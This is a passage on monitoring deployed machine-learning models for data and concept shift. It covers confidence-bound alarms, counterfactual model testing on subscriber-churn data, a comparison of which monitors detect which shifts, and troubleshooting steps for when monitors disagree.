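The operator chooses how large an increase in loss to tolerate. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the reference loss and a lower confidence limit for the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the deployment limit exceeds the reference limit by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator sets. Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it requires nothing of the second model, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled inputs to be independent random draws from the same traffic. The guarantee would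 not hold if staff checked only answers that customers had complained about.

In the experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. On images with slowly increasing noise, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without true labels raised none during the test. When a small language model received harder questions from step 200 on, its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the method raised its alarm at step 450.

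The method therefore saved only a few dozen human labels in these tests, and it needed several thousand machine labels to do so. The alarms were also late, even though Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high. Lowering that limit would delay the alarms further.

Part of the delay comes from averaging the loss over the whole time since deployment. If the support assistant's error rate were 7.17% for 1,000 steps and then jumped to 23.25%, the average would take another 451 steps to rise by five percentage points, even with perfect labels. The method suits lasting damage better than sudden failures, and restarting the average at regular intervals would shorten the delay after a long good period. (An operator who restarts it has to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm between the restarts.)

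### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

When true labels arrive late, an operator can apply the observed shift to old labeled data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops sharply, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software that matches subscribers to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but its errors differ.

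The usual reweighting method gives old subscribers with little recorded listening more weight. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing subscribers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. When listening had really dropped, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the matching had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

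Their own method, counterfactual model testing, treats the two causes separately. It first uses the data pipeline's records to find what has changed, such as how many matches failed or how old the stored listening totals are. It then introduces the same faults into the labelled reference data and reweights those data so that the variables unaffected by the faults have their current distribution. Finally, it runs the model on the result and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

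Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated faults. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data:

| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce faults only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Subscribers leaving | 13.45 | 4.87 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
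| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Doing both was not always best, since assuming no change gave the smallest error for the F1 score on loan defaults. The experiments also favoured the method, because it had complete information about which faults the researchers had introduced. Its errors grew when some faults went unidentified.

The method can also estimate how much performance each repair would restore, which helps rank alarms by importance. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, a substantial share of subscribers failed to match to the table of user profiles in week 6. Repairing this would have restored little performance, less than repairing a changed code for payment methods.

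In week 8 the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. The method assumes that subscribers with the same values of the unaffected variables have the same mix of other features and outcomes as before. If subscribers of the same age and country suddenly become more likely to leave, the method can't detect the change from old labels.

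### Which monitor can detect which change

The table compares five kinds of monitor. "Yes" means the monitor can detect the change with enough data, if the stated condition holds. "Concept shift" here is the pure form, in which the inputs stay the same. A labelled sample is a random sample of current traffic with up-to-date true answers, which the operator uses to measure the error rate and class frequencies.

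| Change | Inputs | Output marginal | Fixed probes | Feature attributions | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible input shift | Yes, if the representation separates the inputs whose shares changed | No | No | Only if it changes how features contribute to the output | Yes, if the error rate or class frequencies change |
| Visible input shift | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | No | Yes, if tested jointly | Yes, on the same condition |
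| Label shift | Yes, if the representation separates the classes | Yes, if the confusion matrix is invertible | No | Yes, if tested jointly, on the same condition as for outputs | Yes |
| Concept shift | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the error rate or class frequencies change |
| Changed model | No | Only if the change alters the overall distribution | Yes, if a probe triggers the changed behaviour | Only if features contribute differently on current traffic | Yes, if the error rate changes |

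The feature attributions column refers to the Shapley values from the earlier example. Mougan Navarro calls monitoring these values "explanation shift" detection. As long as the model is frozen, their joint distribution contains all the information in the distribution of predictions, because each input's values add up to its prediction minus a constant.

Monitoring Shapley values can also reveal some shifts that cancel out in the model's output. In the example by Mougan and colleagues where two features swap ranges, the first feature's Shapley value is x₁ − 0.5, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 before the swap and from 0.5 to 1.5 after it. A feature the model ignores always has a Shapley value of zero, so a shift in that feature alone doesn't change the Shapley values.

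Input monitoring alone misses concept shift and changes to the model. Only a labelled sample can detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same, because the other monitors don't use current true answers. Solozobov tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with simulated shifts and labels delayed by 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every shift that affected the inputs but missed concept shift that left them unchanged. This matters in fraud because criminals try to make their transactions look ordinary.

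### What to check when monitors disagree

When the inputs shift but the outputs do not, an operator should first check for a recording fault, such as a failed match between two databases. If the change is real, the operator should find out which inputs have become more common and whether the evaluation data include enough of them. If they do, the operator can reweight the old test results; otherwise, someone has to label a small sample of the new inputs. If the error rate is acceptable, the operator can make current traffic the new short-term reference so that the same shift doesn't keep raising alarms. If it is too high, those inputs should go elsewhere, for example to staff, until the operator has fixed the problem. The operator would set a new reference after the COIL-100 shift, but would pass the support assistant's new inputs to staff.

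If the outputs shift while the inputs seem steady, the operator should first suspect that the model has changed, because a frozen model's output distribution can't change unless its inputs do. The quickest check is to rerun a fixed set of probe inputs and compare the responses with earlier ones. If the responses have changed, the operator should re-evaluate the model on labelled test data. If they haven't, the input monitor is probably missing something that affects the outputs, such as the retrieved documents or a detail that its representation of the inputs discards. Comparing old and new inputs that led to the output that has become more common can help identify what is missing. The output alarm may also be false, which a second window of data would usually show.

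If both the inputs and the outputs move, an input shift is the most likely cause, but a fixed-probe test is still worthwhile because the provider may have updated the model in the same week. If the test rules out a model change, the operator can test for label shift with Lipton and colleagues' reweighting method. If label shift fits the data, the outputs probably moved because the true mix of classes changed. The error rate may still have changed, because the model can be worse at recognizing some classes than others. If label shift doesn't fit, the same checks apply as when only the inputs move.

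Some labelling has to continue even when monitoring detects no shift, because concept shift changes neither the input distribution nor the output distribution. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, about 75 randomly chosen, labelled queries per period are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 7% to 23%. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would take about 1,400.
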